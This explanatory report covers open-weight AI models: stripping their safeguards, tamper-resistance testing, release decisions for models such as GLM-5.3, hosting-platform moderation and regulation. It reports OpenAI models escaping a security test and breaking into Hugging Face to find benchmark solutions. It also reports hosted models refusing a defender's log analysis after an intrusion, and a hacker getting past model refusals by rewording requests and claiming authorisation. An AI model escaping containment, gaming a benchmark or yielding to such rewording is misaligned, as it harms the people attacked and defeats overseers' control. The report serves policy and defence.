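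Filtering also does little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing threatening messages or convincing scams. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies by other researchers in which filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it. The best results for filtering are therefore in biology, while much of the misuse seen so far, such as hacking and fraud, relies on skills that filtering can't easily remove.

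### When stripping damages the model

Removing safeguards carelessly can badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B to give the most harmful answers possible, without limiting this damage, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The altered model looked very dangerous when judged by its willingness to answer, but much of what it said was probably useless.

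*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a similar result from the developers of Apertus, a family of open-weight models, who tested stripped versions of their own model. The stripped versions gave realistic-looking answers to requests about weapons an attacker might try to make at home, but none of the answers they examined was sufficient by itself or added anything to what is on the web. The developers attribute this to damage from the stripping, but a medium-sized model may not have known enough to begin with. They would need to compare the stripped model's knowledge with the original's to separate the two explanations. Their tests excluded biological and nuclear weapons.

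This damage protects people mainly from attackers who remove a model's safeguards badly and don't notice. More careful attackers avoid most of it, since every model in the *TamperBench* study gave harmful answers within the 10% limit on lost knowledge. Most users can instead download a copy that other people have tried and recommended. A damaged copy can also be dangerous if its user trusts a wrong answer about explosives or chemicals.

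### What a convincing test would have to show

Casper and colleagues describe unsolved problems at every stage. Filters have to work in many languages, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of an expensive training run. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. Some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove thoroughly after training. Some researchers hope for safeguards with mathematically provable limits, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated these on a model as large as those that leading developers release.

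Better testing would at least show which methods are worth pursuing. The gap between inventors' claims and later results is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing. They would need to try many ways of altering a model, with many settings for each, because a defence that stops one often fails against another. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, but studied only refusals, mostly in small models. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have barely tested the defences against several other ways of altering a model, or against combinations of them.

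The testers would also have to measure the model's abilities before the developer adds the safeguard, after the developer adds it, and after tampering. Comparing the first two measurements would reveal a defence that works by making the model worse at everything. The third would show whether the altered model could still help anyone. It should cover what the model knows as well as whether it refuses, using questions the model can't answer by guessing, and testers should repeat it with a search tool or relevant documents supplied. Even a thorough test can't prove that a safeguard is secure, since a better attack may exist. Some policy proposals would have developers publish such tests.

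Finally, the results should include how much money, time, expertise and data it would take to defeat the safeguard. The number of training steps means little on its own, and Casper and colleagues estimate that running thousands of them may cost only tens of dollars. These requirements should be compared with the resources of the most capable person willing to strip the model and share the result, because a safeguard that stops most attackers achieves much less if one succeeds and publishes a copy that the others can download.

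## Release decisions, hosting platforms and the law

A developer controls an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. After that, hosting platforms can refuse to host copies, inference providers can check their customers, and governments can regulate both. But people who already have the files can ignore these measures. Most of these checks are voluntary. The European Union has binding rules for the most powerful models, but they apply mainly to developers.

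### Two decisions to publish

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, and published the weights the next month. Its tests of a deliberately harmful copy supported the decision to publish, partly because another open-weight model could already do almost as much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the baseline for such a comparison keeps changing, and that OpenAI applied its own standards without outside oversight.

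They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. That supports OpenAI's view that holding gpt-oss back would have achieved little. It also means that the least cautious capable developer largely determines what everyone can download. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their safeguards removed have appeared since, but they don't show that OpenAI was wrong, because it had assumed that people would make them and had tested one of its own.

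Z.ai faced a harder release decision in August 2026 because GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits than earlier open-weight models. The company writes on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". With six hours per task, the model completed 130 of 869 exploit tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, and Axios reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

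Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, who it said needed "an open shield". It said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for more. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

Z.ai's page gives scores for the ordinary model but not for a deliberately altered one, the kind OpenAI tested. Testing a model only in its released form can miss what a well-funded group could turn it into. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, through further training alone, and the new model could complete more than three times as many exploit tasks. Another group with the published GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and similar skill might have done the same.

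### What a delay buys

Delaying a release for testing is most useful if the results can still change the decision. Z.ai had already said that the weights would follow in about two weeks, so its testing looks more like preparation for the release than a way to decide whether to release. The safeguards were still weak after the testing, since Fasano and colleagues later bypassed them most of the time with simple methods.

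The extra two weeks gave defenders a little more time. AISI had estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so two weeks adds roughly 7 to 12% to the lag. Z.ai's partners could use the time to find flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix, which often takes longer than two weeks.

The delay may also have helped Z.ai learn how people would try to misuse the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service before the weights came out. During those two weeks, the company could watch for misuse and still refuse requests or ban accounts.

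Government testers would probably have needed more time than Z.ai left between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published that model's weights. An assessment of the same length, started on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, would have ended about a week after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, when anyone could already download the model. The model's page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions.

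OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits, and neither company plans to lift its restrictions after a few weeks. Özcan and colleagues want a similar system for open weights, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in high-stakes fields, access for verified users only. This would preserve some benefits of having the weights, such as privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. But every verified user would hold a full copy, and a single leak would make the model as public as any other open-weight model.

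### Hugging Face's rules

Once a model's weights are released, Hugging Face has more influence than any other company over how easily people find them. Its rules, archived by ConductAtlas as *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibit content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas has recorded no changes to it since archiving began.

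In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards stripped out, which its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same maker still available, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A third version, by different creators, also remained, even though it was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its creators claimed it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and kept the others.

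The company may simply act on the models that people report. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. This lets the maker respond, but it also draws attention to the model and requires people to make their reports in public.

### Unrestricted or made for harm

Hugging Face's rule depends on what a model was designed for, which isn't clear from the fact that its refusals were removed. The person who removed them may want malicious code, erotic fiction or a chatbot that doesn't lecture. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose 2024 work helped explain how models refuse, said he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

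The easiest evidence of a model's purpose is its maker's description, but a rule that relies on descriptions is easy to evade. A maker can delete "for offensive cyber" from the title without changing the model. Honest security testers often call their tools offensive because their job is to attack clients' networks. Under such a rule, a platform could therefore remove their models and leave up an identical one that a fraudster has called "unrestricted".

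How a model was trained is better evidence of its purpose. Fine-tuning a model on malware shows that it was made for malware, which removing its refusals alone does not. Hugging Face could also test how a model responds to requests for malware, but the ordinary GLM-5.3 would do badly too, because its safeguards are so easy to bypass. The company would then have to decide whether to remove one of the best open-weight models in the world.

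The policy already covers possible uses as well as purpose for two kinds of material. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Read literally, this would cover many stripped models, including the two in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot. But ConductAtlas labels this a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere. Extending the rule to malicious code would spare moderators guessing at motives, but would burden anyone who uploads a good programming model.

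### What a platform's ban can do

When one platform bans models, users can move them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in 2025 payment processors pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models of real people. Civitai announced the ban in advance and gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models. Its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

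The payment companies got Civitai to change its policy, and a model that moves to another site may lose some of its audience. But the advance notice gave people time to make copies. A platform that wants to make stripped models scarcer would do better to remove them without warning and coordinate with other registries, though this would be unfair to makers whose models it removed by mistake.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, may soon own Hugging Face. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on the sale in September and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised the site would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". The deal has not closed, but the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging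 Face*.

Nvidia could afford far more moderators, and it has good reason to avoid a scandal because it depends on government export licences. But it also sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and it told investors that government restrictions on open-source AI or on Chinese models could hurt its business. So Nvidia will probably want Hugging Face to deal with the most embarrassing models, and will probably oppose any rule that would greatly shrink the catalogue.

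### Duties for companies that run models

A criminal who wants to run the full GLM-5.3 needs a lot of memory. The model has 753 billion parameters (the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion), so even at 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 377 gigabytes. Many people who want to use it will therefore rent access from an inference provider or rent a server from a cloud company, and governments can regulate both kinds of company.

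In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist malicious hacking. The reporting duty applied only to training, so if a foreign customer rented a server to run a finished model, the company would have had to verify the customer's identity but not report them.

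A duty aimed at stripped models would also have to cover running them. It could require providers to identify their customers, put filters around models that rarely refuse, keep records long enough to notice a pattern, and report serious misuse. Anthropic does most of this for Claude, so this is technically feasible. Smaller providers would find it expensive, and many customers choose a provider because it keeps no record of what they ask.

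Filters also have to be under the provider's control to prevent misuse. SC Media reports that the start-up selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. A business can use it to block embarrassing chatbot responses, but an attacker can leave the limits off.

A provider in a country without such duties could offer the same model, because anyone can download the weights. The duties would still make misuse less convenient, and investigators in participating countries would have a company to ask for information. They would not affect the smaller models that people run on laptops.

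### European rules and their exemptions

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 53, they must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence.

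The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

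Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model of this kind would cross the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. A model that builds exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview might therefore fall below the threshold and be covered only if the Commission designated it.

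The EU AI Act places few obligations on people who remove safeguards from models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing the safeguards from a large model can cost under $200, far less than a third of the cost of training it.

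A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that the code recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. It encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on safeguards that people can remove. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which could end all access to a hosted product but could at most remove the official copies of published weights.

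### American and Chinese policy

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) stressed that the arrangement was voluntary.

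It is unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Testing before release would be especially valuable for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them if testers find something alarming later. But Z.ai and Moonshot, which publish some of the most capable open-weight models, have little reason to show them to the US government before release.

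Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models, and Chatham House mentioned reports of a possible ban on Chinese ones. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using those models but would do little to deter ransomware groups, which already break the law.

The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June worked because Anthropic held the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks once a model is public, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips. Restricting chips could slow the training of the next Chinese model and make large models harder to run at scale, but it wouldn't affect a small model with its safeguards removed on a computer that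 somebody already owns.

China's main rules for generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues describe them as focused mostly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for dangerous abilities. On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI systems to remain under human control and promised cooperation with developing countries through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Chatham House sees the organization largely as a way for China to compete with the United States in setting global norms. Neither the 2023 rules nor the speech specifies when a model is too dangerous to publish.

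Even after copies are public, governments can act against companies that host or sell models whose safeguards have been removed. Existing laws against hacking, fraud and terrorism also apply whichever model a criminal uses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides of the dispute over open release refer to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test. The models targeted the company after inferring that it might have solutions to the benchmark they were working on, reports Shen (2026) in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

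The Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate an intrusion, but the headlines gave it too much credit. The company doesn't say that the model stopped the attack. According to Hugging Face, its own monitoring system had already detected the intrusion, and staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. GLM-5.2 analysed the log and helped them work out what the intruder had done in hours instead of days, which was valuable because they needed to know which credentials to replace. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the episode to argue that closed models are not inherently safer.

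Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 only after the safeguards of hosted models had blocked the analysis, and it had tried American models first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The company did not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

AI companies could fix much of this problem by giving vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions. However, a company using this access would have to arrange it before an attack and would still be sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside firm. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines. That is a good argument for publishing weights, but a much weaker one for models with their safeguards removed, since Hugging Face did not report needing one.

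The episode also illustrates a possible downside of a longer delay. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only about four weeks before the break-in. If it had held the weights back another month, Hugging Face would have needed an older open-weight model, which might have been good enough for reading logs.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that restrictions would mainly hurt legitimate users. Chatham House warns that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would hurt firms that can't afford the largest American companies' prices, and cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes openly shared technology as safe and good for economic growth. According to Nvidia, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter in July in support of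 open weights. Many signatories have a commercial interest in these models, but they also know how losing them would affect their work.

Supporters of open release can also argue that hosted models' safeguards achieve little. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their rules. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised, and got help. If attackers can do this with hosted products, keeping weights private protects people less than it seems to, while defenders lose models they can run and study themselves.

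Opponents reply that the release of a dangerous model can't be undone. Anthropic could ban that hacker and improve its filters, but Z.ai can do neither for a private copy of GLM-5.3. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, describes advanced Chinese AI systems as a serious and growing threat to US national security. Many of the benefits of open weights also don't require the most dangerous models. Farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone don't need a model that can build exploits, so a government could restrict only the most capable releases and preserve much of the benefit.

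Brockman and Anthropic have a commercial interest in this argument, because they sell the closed alternatives. Its point about irreversibility is still sound. The claim that most of the benefits would remain is weaker, since the skills that make GLM-5.3 good at programming also make it good at hacking.

On October 6, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and attributing an attack takes time. CrowdStrike later tentatively linked three October break-ins to a custom version of GLM, but the published account does not establish whether it was GLM-5.3.

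Later that month, there was a wave of critical software flaws that some called "Black October". In response, Lambert reconsidered his earlier position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The wave is good evidence that AI is making software flaws easier to find, but weaker evidence about open weights. Researchers found the best-known flaw, in the programming language PHP, with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

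Much of the disagreement now concerns testing. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests. Iaso (2026) replies in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory testing amounts to a ban. Whether it does depends on what a model must do to pass. If testers examine the model as released, a well-trained open-weight model can pass, and someone can remove its safeguards the next day. If testers remove the safeguards first, every model capable enough to be dangerous will fail, because no known safeguard reliably survives determined tampering.

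A test of the second kind would in effect limit how capable an open-weight model could be. That limit might be justified, particularly for biological weapons, but its supporters should defend it as a limit and say where it lies. Opponents of any limit would have to explain what they would do about a model that could help a novice cause mass casualties. Özcan and colleagues point out that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that the next release will be safe.

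### Defences that work against any model

Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is futile, and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. Evidence from real attacks supports this emphasis, since the groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly exploited familiar, preventable weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses makes a system safer whether the attacker uses Claude, a model with its safeguards removed or no AI at all.

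Installing fixes quickly matters more than it used to, because a model can turn a published fix into an attack before users have installed it. Automatic updates shorten that delay, as do programmes that help the volunteers who maintain widely used software, such as Patch the Planet, which OpenAI announced with the security firm Trail of Bits in June 2026. But finding flaws faster is only useful if someone has time to fix them. Lambert cites a report in October that cyber emergency teams were strained, and expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

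Police can also attack the infrastructure that criminals need. In June 2026, an international operation seized 106 servers and domains belonging to a network that spread malware through fake software updates. Some criminal services return within months of such raids. The raids still slow criminals down and make them warier of one another, as Uren notes, and private models don't protect them from either effect.

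For biological weapons, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening can obstruct someone who has advice from a stripped model, because the model can't supply the material. It is less effective when some companies don't do it, because a customer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't check.

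Sellers of explosives ingredients are in a similar position. EU law already restricts the sale of some of these ingredients to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Some models, both stripped and ordinary, can already give accurate instructions for explosives, so these controls may do more to prevent an attack than further attempts to make models refuse.
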